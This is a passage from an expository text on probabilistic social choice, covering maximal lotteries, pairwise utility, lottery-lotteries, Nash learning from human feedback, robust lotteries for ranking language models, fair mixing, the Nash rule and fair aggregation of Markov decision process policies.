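The *majority margin* M(a, b) is the share of voters who prefer a to b minus the share who prefer b to a. The margins for all pairs form the majority margin matrix, in which M(b, a) = −M(a, b). To compare two lotteries p and q, we draw one option from each and take the expected margin:

M(p, q) = Σ p(a)·q(b)·M(a, b),

where the sum runs over all pairs of options. A lottery p is maximal if M(p, q) ≥ 0 for every lottery q.

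A maximal lottery is also, by definition, an optimal strategy in a simple game. Two players each name an option, and the player whose option loses the majority vote pays the other the margin. The game is zero-sum, because one player's gain is the other's loss, and symmetric, because both players have the same choices and payoffs. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that each player has a strategy with the best possible worst case. By symmetry, that worst case is an expected payoff of zero, so a maximal lottery always exists.

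The budget example that Brandl and Brandt use contains a cycle with unequal margins. Call the four proposals W, X, Y and Z. The 100 delegates rank them as follows.

| Delegates | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 25 | W, X, Y, Z |
| 20 | X, W, Y, Z |
| 45 | Y, W, Z, X |
| 10 | Z, X, Y, W |

W beats X by 40 votes, X beats Y by 10, and Y beats W by 10. Z loses to both W and Y by 80, so we can leave it out for now. A lottery over the other three is unbeaten if its expected margin is at least zero against each of them:

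- against W: 10·p(Y) − 40·p(X) ≥ 0
- against X: 40·p(W) − 10·p(Y) ≥ 0
- against Y: 10·p(X) − 10·p(W) ≥ 0

Together these give p(Y) ≥ 4p(X) ≥ 4p(W) ≥ p(Y), so all four quantities are equal. The solution is 1/6 for W, 1/6 for X and 2/3 for Y. This lottery also beats Z, by an expected 65 votes.

In any cycle of three options, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Y gets the largest share, even though it beats W only narrowly, because W beats X by a large margin. To avoid losing to W, the lottery needs four times as much probability on Y as on X. Since the options here are budgets, the delegates can adopt the mixture itself, without any randomness. It gives about 25% to education, 27% to transport, 30% to health and 18% to the military.

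### Properties of maximal lotteries

A Condorcet winner has a positive margin against every other option, so the only maximal lottery chooses it with certainty. In the group of two camps, A is the Condorcet winner whether b is 0.7 or 0.45. The smaller camp has no influence on the result, a common objection to majority rule.

If every voter prefers one option to another, the chosen lottery gives the worse option no probability. Otherwise, moving that option's probability to the better one would produce a lottery that beats the original.

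Exact copies of an option share its probability and leave the other probabilities unchanged. In the earlier colour example, blue is the Condorcet winner, so a maximal lottery chooses blue however many shades of it there are, and identical shades split the probability. Halpern and colleagues point out that near-copies can change the lottery, however close they are. Suppose that A and B tie, so that every lottery over them is maximal. If we add a near-copy of B that ties with B but beats A by one vote, A's probability must fall to zero.

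If the same lottery is maximal for two separate groups, it is also maximal for the merged group, because the merged margins are a weighted average of the two groups' margins. This is the lottery version of the separability condition that the Copeland rule and LCPO violate. Garrabrant (2022) explains in *Voting Theory Introduction* that, for rules that return a single winner from rankings, this kind of consistency conflicts with choosing the Condorcet winner. Allowing the rule to return a lottery removes the conflict.

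A linear program can find a maximal lottery quickly. A lottery's margin against another lottery q is an average of its margins against single options, so it is enough to check the m single options, each of which gives one linear inequality. With an odd number of voters and no ties in their rankings, there is exactly one maximal lottery.

### Arrow's axioms over all mixtures

Arrow's impossibility result still holds when voters and the group both rank lotteries by expected utility. Brandl and Brandt avoid it by not requiring rankings of lotteries to be transitive or to satisfy the independence axiom.

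They keep continuity and convexity. A preference is *continuous* if sufficiently small changes to two mixtures never undo a strict preference between them. It is *convex* if, whenever p and r are both better than q, every mixture of p and r is also better than q, and the same holds for "worse" and for the versions that allow indifference. Hugo Sonnenschein proved in 1971 that a continuous and convex preference has an unbeaten element in every closed convex set of mixtures, even if the preference contains cycles. When mixtures are available, this result removes theorists' usual defense of transitivity, which is that there may be no best choice without it.

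If such a preference also satisfies a technical condition called symmetry, a function φ can represent it, with φ(p, q) positive exactly when the voter prefers p to q. The function is linear in each argument, and φ(q, p) = −φ(p, q). Expected utility is the special case φ(p, q) = U(p) − U(q).

*Pairwise utility* is a different special case. For single options, φ(a, b) is 1 if the voter prefers a to b, −1 if the voter prefers b to a, and 0 if indifferent. The voter therefore prefers p to q if, when one option is drawn from each, the option from p is more likely to be the better one than the option from q. A delegate who ranks the budgets W, X, Y, Z prefers a mixture of two-thirds W and one-third Y to X, because a draw from the mixture is better than X two times out of three. The same delegate is indifferent between Y and an even mixture of W and Z.

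Brandl and Brandt ask for which preferences some rule can satisfy PO and IIA over all mixtures while treating voters equally. They require the set of allowed preferences, the *domain*, to be reasonably rich:

- It treats all options alike.
- It allows voters to be indifferent between everything.
- It contains the reverse of every preference it contains.
- For any preference and any set of up to four options, it contains a preference that agrees on those options and places some further option below them all.

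They prove that there is a single largest domain of this kind. Voters may rank the options in any order, with or without ties, but they must compare mixtures by pairwise utility. Exactly one rule on this domain satisfies PO and IIA and treats voters equally. This rule adds up the voters' functions φ, which gives the majority margins multiplied by the number of voters. The group's favourite mixtures are therefore the maximal lotteries.

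Unlike a sum of ordinary utilities, this rule satisfies IIA, because every strict preference between two options counts as 1, whatever the other options are. Brandl and Brandt apply IIA only to sets that contain all the mixtures of some list of options. If IIA applied to every convex set of mixtures, their rule would violate it and the impossibility result would hold again.

The impossibility also mostly returns if the group's ranking must satisfy expected utility. Brandl and Brandt show that the axioms can then hold only if each voter sorts the options into at most two classes, such as acceptable and unacceptable. With at least four options, approval voting, which ranks options by how many voters accept them, is the only rule that satisfies the axioms and treats voters equally.

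### What pairwise utility leaves out

In the triangle of lotteries, expected utility gives parallel indifference lines. Under pairwise utility, the indifference lines of a voter who ranks A over B over C all meet at one point outside the triangle, where both coordinates equal 1. The line through the corner B therefore has a slope of 1 and passes through the even lottery between A and C, so the voter is indifferent between that lottery and B.

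Voters who rank C over B over A have the same lines but opposite preferences, so both camps count as indifferent between B and the even lottery, whatever b is. The theorem's version of PO therefore does not reflect that both camps prefer B when b = 0.7 and the lottery when b = 0.45.

Brandl and Brandt cite experiments in which people's choices fit pairwise utility. But it can make even one person's preferences cyclic. Suppose a voter ranks five options from 1, the best, to 5, the worst, and compares these lotteries:

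- p gives a 40% chance of option 1 and a 60% chance of option 4.
- q gives option 3 for certain.
- r gives a 60% chance of option 2 and a 40% chance of option 5.

The voter prefers q to p because option 3 is better than the draw from p 60% of the time. For the same reason, the voter prefers r to q. But the voter also prefers p to r, because the draw from p is better than the draw from r 64% of the time.

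The usual objection to such preferences is the *money pump*. A trader could lead the voter around the cycle indefinitely, charging a small fee for each swap. Brandl (2018), in *Zero-Sum Games in Social Choice and Game Theory*, replies that a voter who could choose from all mixtures of p, q and r at once would pick an unbeaten one and refuse every later swap. This reply fails if the voter receives the offers one at a time.

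### Majority votes between lotteries

Suppose instead that voters judge lotteries by expected utility and vote directly between them. There may then be no unbeaten lottery.

When three voters each want to be dictator, every lottery over who rules loses a majority vote to some other lottery. Suppose each voter has utility 1 for ruling and 0 for being ruled by either of the others, so a voter's expected utility is that voter's chance of becoming dictator. Writing a lottery as the three voters' chances in order, two of the three prefer (1/2, 1/2, 0) to equal thirds. But (0, 0.6, 0.4) beats (1/2, 1/2, 0), because the second and third voters both gain. Any lottery can be beaten this way, because two voters can always take the third's positive chance and share it between themselves. Majority preferences can also form a cycle: (0, 0.6, 0.4) beats (0.6, 0.4, 0), (0.4, 0, 0.6) beats (0, 0.6, 0.4),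 and (0.6, 0.4, 0) beats (0.4, 0, 0.6).

Sonnenschein's theorem does not apply here because the majority's preference is not convex. A majority prefers each of (1/2, 1/2, 0), (1/2, 0, 1/2) and (0, 1/2, 1/2) to (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), but mixing those three lotteries equally gives (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) itself.

Under majority rule, every mixture may lose to some other mixture. Brandl and Brandt cite Richard Zeckhauser's 1969 paper on majority rule with lotteries for this point. Maximal lotteries avoid the problem by having each voter compare one option drawn from each lottery, instead of the two lotteries' expected utilities.

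That change has a drawback when voters care about expected utility. Suppose the three would-be dictators have a fourth option, anarchy, which gives each of them a utility of 0.2. Anarchy beats each dictator by two votes to one, so the maximal lottery selects it with certainty. Yet all three voters would prefer to draw the dictator at random, which gives each an expected utility of one third. If anarchy were worth 0.9 to each voter, the rankings would be the same and anarchy would be the right choice.

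### Lotteries over lotteries

Garrabrant's introduction opens a sequence of posts that uses the anarchy example to argue for a new rule, *maximal lottery-lotteries*. The rule treats every lottery over the original options as an option, which voters judge by expected utility. The group then looks for a maximal lottery over this infinite set of lotteries. To reach a decision, it draws a lottery from this outer lottery, and then draws an option from that lottery.

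The example of the three would-be dictators shows how this can work. Suppose the outer lottery makes each voter's chance of ruling uniformly distributed between 0 and 2/3, while the three chances always sum to 1. We can do this by drawing a number t uniformly between 0 and 1. If t is below one half, the three voters' chances are 2t/3, 2t/3 + 1/3 and 2/3 − 4t/3. Otherwise they are 2t/3, 2t/3 − 1/3 and 4/3 − 4t/3.

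Suppose a rival lottery gives the voters chances x₁, x₂ and x₃ of ruling. With probability at least 1 − 1.5xᵢ, voter i prefers the lottery drawn from the outer one to the rival. These probabilities add up to at least 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, so on average at least half of the voters prefer the drawn lottery, and no rival wins. A rival that includes anarchy does worse because it gives the voters a smaller total utility. Each voter ends up ruling with probability one third, which everyone prefers to anarchy.

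Garrabrant presented the rule's properties as conjectures. The main one is *lottery independence*, under which adding an option that stands for a lottery over existing options should not change any option's final chance of winning. The rule violates the ordinary Condorcet condition, since it does not choose anarchy in the example. A weaker condition replaces it, requiring an option to win for certain only if it beats every lottery over the options.

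Garrabrant also claimed at first that the rule is consistent when electorates merge, but later doubted this. If two electorates share a maximal outer lottery, it remains maximal when they merge. But they could have different outer lotteries that give the same final probabilities, and then this argument for consistency fails. A conjecture that the rule is the only one with a certain set of properties depended on consistency, so it is also in doubt.

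A more basic problem is that the rule may not always produce a result. Garrabrant could not prove that maximal lottery-lotteries exist. With finitely many options, the minimax theorem guarantees a maximal lottery. Here there are infinitely many options, and a tiny change in a lottery can break a tie and make a voter's support jump from one side to the other. Standard extensions of the theorem to infinite games require payoffs that don't jump in this way.

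Later posts by the pseudonymous writer lorxus prove an existence result for a different rule, the Nash bargaining solution, which is a well-known rule for dividing the gains from an agreement. It selects a lottery-lottery that maximises the geometric mean of the voters' expected utilities, instead of one that is unbeaten by majority. A maximum exists because a continuous function on a closed and bounded set always has one. According to a note at the top of lorxus's post, it is not quite about the same thing as Garrabrant's sequence.

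The difference is large in the group with two camps. Sixty percent of the voters like A best, so choosing A for certain is unbeaten under Garrabrant's definition whether b is 0.7 or 0.45. The geometric mean gives B for certain when b = 0.7, and a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of C when b = 0.45.

The second level of lotteries also has no effect under lorxus's definition, because expected utility depends only on the final probabilities. Many lottery-lotteries produce the same final probabilities, so, as lorxus finds, the solution is not unique. In place of consistency, lorxus proposes *modularity*, which requires that when two electorates merge, the outcome score at least as well, by their weighted geometric mean, as letting either electorate decide alone or drawing lots between them. These results leave open whether lottery-lotteries that satisfy Garrabrant's original definition always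 exist.

### Nash learning from human feedback

A language model's policy is already a lottery over responses to a prompt. In 2023, Munos and colleagues proposed *Nash learning from human feedback*, which trains a policy to do well against every other policy instead of fitting a reward. The developer looks for the policy π that maximises the smallest value of

P(π over π′) = the probability that an annotator prefers a response from π to a response from π′,

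where π′ can be any policy. For a single prompt with a finite list of responses, the solution is a maximal lottery. The annotators' preference probabilities replace the margins, and since P(a over b) = ½ + ½M(a, b), both games have the same optimal strategies.

That equation holds only if indifference counts as half a win. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* gives a proof that includes this term. Suppose A and C are the only responses and 60% of annotators prefer A. If identical responses counted as a loss for both policies, a policy would gain nothing by matching its opponent, and the policy with the best worst-case win rate would give A only 40% of the time. When ties count as half, the best policy always gives A. In practice, annotators usually have to pick one response, and if indifferent annotators pick at random, the recorded choices already count indifference as half a win on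 average. Developers also have to randomise the order of the responses, because people may favour whichever they see first.

Developers can't list all possible responses, so they approximate the solution through self-play, training the policy against responses from its own earlier versions. They also usually keep a Kullback-Leibler penalty for diverging from the original model. Halpern and colleagues describe a version that applies this penalty, multiplied by a constant τ, to each of the two competing policies. The resulting game has exactly one equilibrium.

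The penalty restores some of the variety that a Condorcet winner would remove. If the original model gives responses A and C equally often and the group splits 60–40 in favor of A, the equilibrium odds of A against C are e^(0.1/τ). The policy gives A 73% of the time at τ = 0.1 and more than 99.9% of the time at τ = 0.01. Halpern and colleagues also report a welfare guarantee for the method, which depends on what can be inferred about utilities from comparisons.

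### Training a model to choose a colour

*Jackpot!* compares the two kinds of training on a very small task, in which the prompt asks for a favourite colour among red, blue and green. The researchers started with a version of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, that had no instruction training. For each experiment they generated 2,048 comparisons. For each comparison, they drew two colours and one simulated person at random and recorded which colour that person preferred.

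They trained one copy of the model with proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, using a reward model fitted to the comparisons. They trained another with self-play preference optimisation, a method that approximates a maximal lottery.

| Simulated preferences | Standard training | Self-play training |
|---|---|---|
| 2 people: red, green, blue; 3 people: blue, red, green | Red, almost always | Blue, almost always |
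| The same people without green | Blue, almost always | Blue, almost always |
| Three equal groups forming a cycle | Green, always | Each colour about a third of the time |

The first two rows show a failure of independence. Under standard training, adding green changes the answer from blue to red, although nobody changes their mind about red and blue. In the third row, all three colours have the same Borda score, so small random differences between their fitted rewards decide the result. Training amplifies these differences until the model always gives one colour.

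These results agree with the theory, but the experiments tested it under easy conditions. They used only three options, each a single word. The researchers note that standard training approaches certainty only when the penalty is weak, so a stronger penalty would have made the contrast smaller. The cycle also had equal margins, which make the maximal lottery uniform. An unequal cycle, such as the one in the budget example, would have tested whether training finds the right probabilities as well as whether it keeps some variety. The simulated people also had known rankings, whereas a developer has to estimate preferences that may vary with the context of a conversation.

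### Choosing between language models

Maximal lotteries can also compare whole models. On leaderboards such as LMArena, people submit a prompt, see answers from two models and vote for the better one. The site ranks the models with a Bradley-Terry fit. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, instead treat the models as options and compute majority margins from the votes. Their method produces a top tier of models, those with positive probability in some maximal lottery, rather than a full ranking.

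Their main concern is that the lottery can change abruptly when the mix of voters changes slightly. In their example, English speakers prefer model 1 to models 2 and 3, and model 2 to model 3. Spanish speakers' preferences form a cycle in which 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1. Within each group, every margin is 0.6. With 51% of the weight on English speakers, model 1 is the Condorcet winner and gets all the probability. At 49%, model 3 narrowly beats model 1, and the maximal lottery gives models 1 and 3 about 49.5% each and model 2 about 1%.

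Khalaf and colleagues propose *robust lotteries*, which maximise the worst-case margin when the groups' weights are uncertain. A constant ρ sets how much of the total weight may move between groups. At ρ = 0 the robust lottery is an ordinary maximal lottery, and at ρ = 1 it protects against every possible mix of groups, including a population of only one group. In the example with ρ = 1, the robust lottery puts two-thirds on model 1 and one-third on model 2. Its win rate is at least 40% in each language against any opponent. The win rate of model 1 alone can fall to 20%, when Spanish speakers compare it with model 3, and that of a lottery with equal weight on all three models can fall to 30%.

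Robust lotteries are still unaffected by exact copies and can still be found with a linear program. A model gets all the probability if it loses to no rival in any group and beats each rival in at least one group. But robust lotteries lose the consistency property for merged populations, because merging can change which mix of voters is the worst case.

The main experiment uses LMArena votes from April to July 2025. Khalaf and colleagues kept 23 of the 53 models so that most pairs would have enough votes. They then grouped the votes by the language of the prompt, which left 26,172 votes in English, 4,842 in Polish, 3,530 in Russian and 2,565 in Chinese. They computed each lottery from 80% of the votes, tested it on the remaining 20%, and repeated the procedure on 200 resampled datasets.

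The ordinary maximal lottery on the pooled votes chose only Gemini 2.5 Pro. The robust lottery at ρ = 1 divided its probability among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. On the held-out votes, raising ρ improved the win rate in the worst-off language group and slightly lowered it in the best-off groups. The gap between the win rates on the votes used for fitting and the held-out votes fell from about 6% at ρ = 0 to about 2% at ρ = 1, so part of the ordinary lottery's apparent advantage came from fitting chance patterns in the sample.

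The evidence that language groups disagree is weaker than it appears. For each pair of models, Khalaf and colleagues calculate a reversal rate, the chance that two language groups drawn in proportion to their votes have opposite majorities. The five highest rates are between 42% and 47%. The published vote counts reproduce these figures only if the same language can be drawn twice, so the highest possible rate is 50%.

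Those five are also the most extreme of 253 pairs, and some of the majorities are based on very few votes. For example, English speakers preferred Mistral Medium to Llama 4 Maverick in 127 comparisons, while speakers of the other three languages favoured Llama in samples of 19, 30 and 14. With samples this small, some reversals would occur by chance even if all the groups had the same preferences.

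Khalaf and colleagues found the same trade-off in HUMAINE, a dataset that records annotators' backgrounds. They used 15 of its 33 models and grouped votes by ethnicity, with 1,392 to 14,266 votes per group. As ρ increased, the worst-off groups gained more than the best-off groups lost, as in LMArena.

The choice of groups and of ρ matters as much as the choice of weights does when a group adds up utilities. At ρ = 1, the Chinese prompts, with 7% of the LMArena votes, can determine the worst case as easily as the English prompts, with 71%. Language was the only grouping available in that dataset, and dividing the same voters differently could produce a different lottery.

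## The view that each part of the group should shape a share of the mixture

A maximal lottery gives the smaller of the two camps no influence, because A wins every majority vote. When a mixture stands for shares of time, money or a model's responses, each part of the group can instead control a share proportional to its size.

### Random dictatorship

The simplest rule of this kind is *random dictatorship*, which picks one voter at random and adopts that voter's favourite option. Each option's probability equals the share of voters who rank it first. In the two-camp group, A gets 0.6 and C gets 0.4, whatever b is.

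The main argument for this rule is that it gives voters no reason to lie. A rule is *strategyproof* if no voter can raise their own expected utility by misreporting their preferences. Allan Gibbard proved in 1977 that, with at least three options and no ties in the rankings, random dictatorship is the only strategyproof rule that treats voters equally and never chooses an option if there is another that everyone prefers. Brandl, Brandt and Suksompong (2015), in *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences*, credit Aanund Hylland with showing in 1980 that even when voters report utilities instead of rankings, the only reasonable strategyproof rules are forms of random dictatorship.

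When b = 0.7, the lottery gives the larger camp an expected utility of 0.6 and the smaller camp 0.4, while B would give everybody 0.7. *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains* (2023) treats Gibbard's theorem as a negative result for this reason, saying that random dictatorships "cannot compromise".

If the rule were repaired by switching to B whenever every voter prefers it to the lottery, voters could gain by lying about their favourites. Suppose there are 100 voters, and 59 of the 60 in the larger camp value B at 0.595, while everybody else values it at 0.7. The 59 prefer the lottery, which is worth 0.6 to them. If the 60th member of their camp pretends to like C best, the lottery becomes 59% A and 41% C, which is worth only 0.59 to the 59. Everybody now prefers B, and the liar's utility rises from 0.6 to 0.7.

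*Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* examines rules that have to be strategyproof only for voters with certain utilities. One such rule adopts an option outright if all but k voters rank it first, and otherwise uses random dictatorship. Voters have no reason to lie under this rule if the utility gap between their first and second options is at least k times the gap between their second and last. For the two camps, this requires b to be at most 1/(k + 1). If voters are nearly indifferent between their top two options, no strategyproof rule that avoids unanimously worse options can guarantee an option much more than its share of first places. More decisive rules are therefore available mainly when voters care most about their favourites and would gain little from a compromise.

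When rankings contain ties, random dictatorship is usually extended to *random serial dictatorship*, which puts the voters in a random order and lets each in turn narrow the options down to their favourites among those left. In an example from Brandl and colleagues with four voters, this rule gives four options probabilities of 5/12, 5/12, 1/12 and 1/12, although every voter would prefer an even lottery between the first two. They prove that, with at least four voters and four options, no extension of random dictatorship to rankings with ties can treat voters and options equally, be strategyproof even in a weak sense, and never choose a lottery when every voter would prefer another.

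### Fair shares of a mixture

Ties are unavoidable when voters simply like or dislike each option. Anna Bogomolnaia, Hervé Moulin and Richard Stong studied fairness in this setting in 2005, and Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2017), in *Fair mixing*, developed it further. A voter's utility is the total weight on the options they like, such as the share of a club's meetings that they can attend. Each of the n voters owns 1/n of the decision power, which leads to several conditions on a mixture:

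- *Individual fair share.* Every voter has a utility of at least 1/n.
- *Unanimous fair share.* If s voters like exactly the same options, each of them has a utility of at least s/n.
- *Group fair share.* For any s voters, the options that at least one of them likes have a total weight of at least s/n.
- *Average fair share.* If s voters all like some option, their average utility is at least s/n.
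- *Core fair share.* No s voters can object to the mixture. They can object if, by choosing how to use a share s/n and getting nothing from the rest, they could make one of themselves better off and none worse off.

The mixtures that satisfy the last condition form the *core*, a term from cooperative game theory. Suppose voter 1 likes only a, voter 2 likes a and b, voter 3 likes only b, and voter 4 likes only c. A mixture of 35% a, 35% b and 30% c satisfies average fair share. But the first three voters have three quarters of the decision power. By splitting that evenly between a and b, they would get utilities of 0.375, 0.75 and 0.375 instead of 0.35, 0.7 and 0.35, so the mixture is not in the core.

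A mixture is *efficient* if no other mixture makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong proved that no rule that treats voters and options equally can be efficient and strategyproof while guaranteeing individual fair share. Aziz and colleagues compare three rules that each give up something different.

| Rule | Efficient | Strategyproof | Fairness to groups |
|---|---|---|---|
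| Egalitarian | Yes | Only if the group can bar voters from options they claim to dislike | None |
| Conditional utilitarian | No | Yes | Group fair share |
| Nash | Yes | No | Average and core fair share |

The *egalitarian rule* makes the lowest utility as high as possible, then the next lowest, and so on. The result does not depend on how many voters share the same preferences, so if 99 voters like only a and one likes only b, each option gets half the weight.

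The *conditional utilitarian rule* is a version of random dictatorship in which each voter assigns their 1/n of the weight to whichever of their liked options has the most supporters, splitting it equally if several tie. Suppose voters 3 and 4 like a, voters 3 and 5 like b, voters 1 and 4 like c, and voters 1, 2 and 5 like d. The rule gives a weight of 0.2 to a, 0.1 each to b and c, and 0.6 to d. Moving the weight from b and c to a and d in equal parts would raise voter 2's utility from 0.6 to 0.7 and leave everybody else's unchanged. In the worst case, another mixture could multiply everybody's utility by a factor that grows with the cube root of n. But in simulations with small groups, this rule produced slightly more total utility than the other two.

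### Maximising the product of utilities

The *Nash rule* applies the Nash bargaining solution to ordinary mixtures. It chooses a mixture that maximises the product of the voters' utilities, or equivalently the sum of their logarithms. The rule works for any non-negative linear utilities, and the mixture it chooses is always in the core.

To see why, let z be the Nash mixture and y any other mixture. A small step from z towards y cannot raise the sum of the logarithms, so the derivative in that direction is at most zero:

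Σ (Uᵢ(y) − Uᵢ(z)) / Uᵢ(z) ≤ 0, or equivalently Σ Uᵢ(y) / Uᵢ(z) ≤ n.

Suppose s voters object to z because they would rather use their share s/n on y. Then (s/n)·Uᵢ(y) is at least Uᵢ(z) for each of them and larger for at least one. Each of their ratios Uᵢ(y)/Uᵢ(z) is therefore at least n/s, and the sum of these s ratios exceeds n. The other voters' ratios cannot be negative, so the total also exceeds n, which contradicts the inequality.

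The same inequality tests whether a mixture z is the Nash mixture. Since its left side is linear in y, checking single options is enough. After division by n, the condition is that the average of uᵢ(x)/Uᵢ(z) over all voters is at most 1 for every option x, and exactly 1 for every option with positive weight in z. The averages for the group of two camps are as follows.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
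| b = 0.7, z = B | 0.6/0.7 = 0.86 | 0.42/0.7 + 0.28/0.7 = 1 | 0.4/0.7 = 0.57 |
| b = 0.45, z = 60% A and 40% C | 0.6/0.6 = 1 | 0.27/0.6 + 0.18/0.4 = 0.9 | 0.4/0.4 = 1 |

The Nash rule therefore selects the compromise when b = 0.7 and gives the same result as random dictatorship when b = 0.45. At b = 0.55 it gives A 11% and B 89%, whereas adding up the utilities would select A alone.

The rule can also be interpreted as a market. In 1970 the economist Duncan Foley, drawing on ideas that Erik Lindahl published in 1919, described an equilibrium in which each person faces personal prices for public goods and everybody demands the same bundle. *The Core of the Participatory Budgeting Problem* (Fain, Goel and Munagala, 2016) used this *Lindahl equilibrium* to find budgets in the core. With linear utilities, each voter receives 1/n of the budget, and voter i pays a price of uᵢ(x)/(n·Uᵢ(z)) for each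 unit of option x. Each voter can then just afford z and cannot afford anything they like better. For every option that receives money, the voters' prices sum to 1, so together they pay its full cost.

*Funding Public Projects* (2020) explains that under this guarantee, if 30% of people value only a certain set of projects, those projects get at least 30% of the money. *Computing Lindahl Equilibrium for Public Goods with and without Funding Caps* (2025) points out that the guarantee fails when some projects can absorb only a limited amount. The proof compares z with a mixture that spends the whole budget the way the objecting voters would spend their share, and a cap may rule out that mixture.

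Unlike a sum of utilities, the Nash rule does not depend on the scale of anyone's utility, since doubling one voter's utilities doubles every product. It does depend on where each voter's zero is. When the group is dividing money, a voter's natural zero is no spending on projects they value. For lotteries, the usual zero is the voter's worst option, which brings back the difficulty with relative utilitarianism. Suppose b = 0.7 and the earlier option D, worth 0 to the larger camp and −1 to the smaller, is added. With zero at D, the smaller camp's utilities for A, B and C become 1, 1.7 and 2. The Nash rule then gives A 52% and B 48%, although D gets nothing.

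Voters can also gain by lying under this rule. If b = 0.7 but everyone in the larger camp reports 0.45, the result changes from B alone to 27% A and 73% B. The liars' true utility rises from 0.7 to 0.78, and the smaller camp's falls to 0.51. Aziz and colleagues show that manipulation is possible even if the group can bar voters from options they claim to dislike. Their constructed example has 860 voters, and a computer search found one with 36.

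Some theorists object to measuring a voter's share by utility at all. *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) measures it by the total probability of the voter's favourite options, on the view that representation has value apart from its results. By that standard, choosing B is unfair to everybody even when b = 0.7, because B is nobody's favourite. Random dictatorship becomes the natural rule, and voters give up some utility in exchange for representation.

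### Policies as points in a polytope

*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) applies this kind of fairness to decisions that unfold over time. The setting is a *Markov decision process*, which consists of states, actions, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. All the voters face the same process, but each voter i has their own reward Rᵢ(s, a) for taking action a in state s. The group must choose one policy.

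A voter's average reward is not linear in a policy's action probabilities. For example, a policy might control a shared heater by switching it off with probability p at each step when it is on, and switching it on with probability q when it is off. In the long run, the heater is on for a share q/(p + q) of the time. With q = 0.5, that share is 83% when p = 0.1 and 36% when p = 0.9. Halfway between these policies, at p = 0.5, the share is 50%, but the average of 83% and 36% is about 60%.

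Linearity returns if we describe a policy by how often it does things. Let d(s, a) be the long-run share of steps at which the process is in state s and the policy takes action a. These frequencies are never negative and sum to 1, and the process must enter each state as often as it is there:

Σₐ d(s, a) = Σ P(s | s′, a′)·d(s′, a′),

where the right side sums over all states s′ and actions a′. All these conditions are linear, so the possible lists of frequencies form a convex shape with flat sides, the *state-action occupancy polytope*. A voter's average reward is

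Jᵢ = Σ d(s, a)·Rᵢ(s, a) = ⟨d, Rᵢ⟩.

This is the feature model again, with the frequencies as the feature vector and the voter's rewards as the parameter vector. Dividing d(s, a) by the total frequency of state s gives the policy's action probabilities. For the heater, the midpoint between the two lists of frequencies gives a policy with p ≈ 0.34, which keeps the heater on 60% of the time. A similar polytope exists for rewards that count less the later they arrive. With only one state, the polytope is the set of lotteries over actions, which for three actions is the triangle of lotteries.

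If rewards depend only on a few features of states and actions, a linear map turns this polytope into a smaller one whose points are expected feature totals, as in *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* (2026). The possible impact vectors in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* also form a convex set, so a developer can maximise total utility while limiting the harm to any person or group.

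### Volume instead of counting

Alamdari and colleagues reject adding up people's rewards because each person's weight in the sum depends on the scale of their rewards, which behaviour does not reveal. Voting rules avoid this problem by using only rankings, but they need to count options. Even a process with 243 states and 6 actions, the size used in the paper's experiments, has about 10^189 policies that never randomise.

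They solve this by defining a policy's rank for a voter as the share of the polytope's volume taken up by policies the voter likes less. This is also the chance that the voter prefers the policy to one drawn uniformly from the polytope. Changing the scale or zero of a voter's rewards does not affect this rank.

The lotteries form a triangle, so volume here means area. The larger camp's indifference line through B meets the edge between A and C where A has probability b, so lotteries worse than B for that camp fill a share b of the area. The ranks of three lotteries are as follows.

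| | Larger camp, b = 0.7 | Smaller camp, b = 0.7 | Larger camp, b = 0.45 | Smaller camp, b = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 70% | 70% | 45% | 45% |
| 60% A and 40% C | 51% | 23% | 71% | 36% |
| 50% A and 50% C | 36% | 36% | 55% | 55% |

The method uses only rankings, but the ranks depend on b because a ranking of all lotteries contains information about intensity that a ranking of three options lacks.

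Volume has its own weakness, because it depends on how the designer lists the actions. Adding an exact copy of C turns the triangle into a tetrahedron. With b = 0.7, B's rank then rises to 91% for the larger camp and falls to 49% for the smaller, so a rule designed to equalise ranks will move towards C. Borda scores are also sensitive to duplicates.

### The proportional veto core

In 1981 Moulin proposed that any x% of the voters should be able to veto x% of the options. In the volume version, a group with a share s/n of the voters *blocks* a policy if all its members prefer to it every policy in some set with more than 1 − s/n of the total volume. The policies that no group blocks form the *proportional veto core*. The formal definition adds a small tolerance ε to the required volume, and up to that tolerance every policy in the core is Pareto optimal, because all the voters together can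 veto everything.

This core is never empty, and a procedure that Chaudhury and colleagues devised for training a model shared by several parties finds a policy in it. Each voter in turn cuts away the part of the remaining polytope that they like least. Each cut removes slightly less than 1/n of the original volume, so some policies are left at the end. No voter prefers anything they cut away to a policy that is left. For any s voters, the set of policies they all prefer to a remaining one therefore excludes everything they cut, which is about s/n of the volume, so the set is too small for them to block that policy, given the tolerance. Finding each cut takes a binary search with repeated volume estimates, for which fast randomised algorithms exist.

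In the group of two camps, the larger camp blocks any lottery that it prefers to less than 60% of all lotteries, and the smaller camp's threshold is 40%. With b = 0.7, neither camp can block B. With b = 0.45, the larger camp blocks both B and the even lottery, and the smaller camp blocks the Nash mixture, which gives A 60% and C 40%. Among lotteries between A and C, only those that give A 53% to 58% survive. The Nash mixture is therefore in the core for shares of utility but outside the core for vetoes.

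### Quantile fairness

A policy is *q-quantile fair* if every voter ranks it at q or higher. Babichenko and colleagues introduced the idea in 2024 for dividing indivisible items. Alamdari and colleagues prove that a policy with q = 1/e, about 37%, always exists for any number of voters with any preferences. The earlier guarantee for items was half as large and depended on an unproved conjecture.

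The proof uses the polytope's centroid, its centre of mass. Branko Grünbaum proved in 1960 that any flat cut through the centroid of a k-dimensional convex shape leaves at least (k/(k + 1))^k of the volume on each side, which is always more than 1/e. Each voter's indifference surface through the centroid is such a cut. For the triangle, the guarantee is 4/9, or about 44%. No better general guarantee is possible. If there is one state and each voter wants a different action, some voter's favourite gets no more than an equal share.

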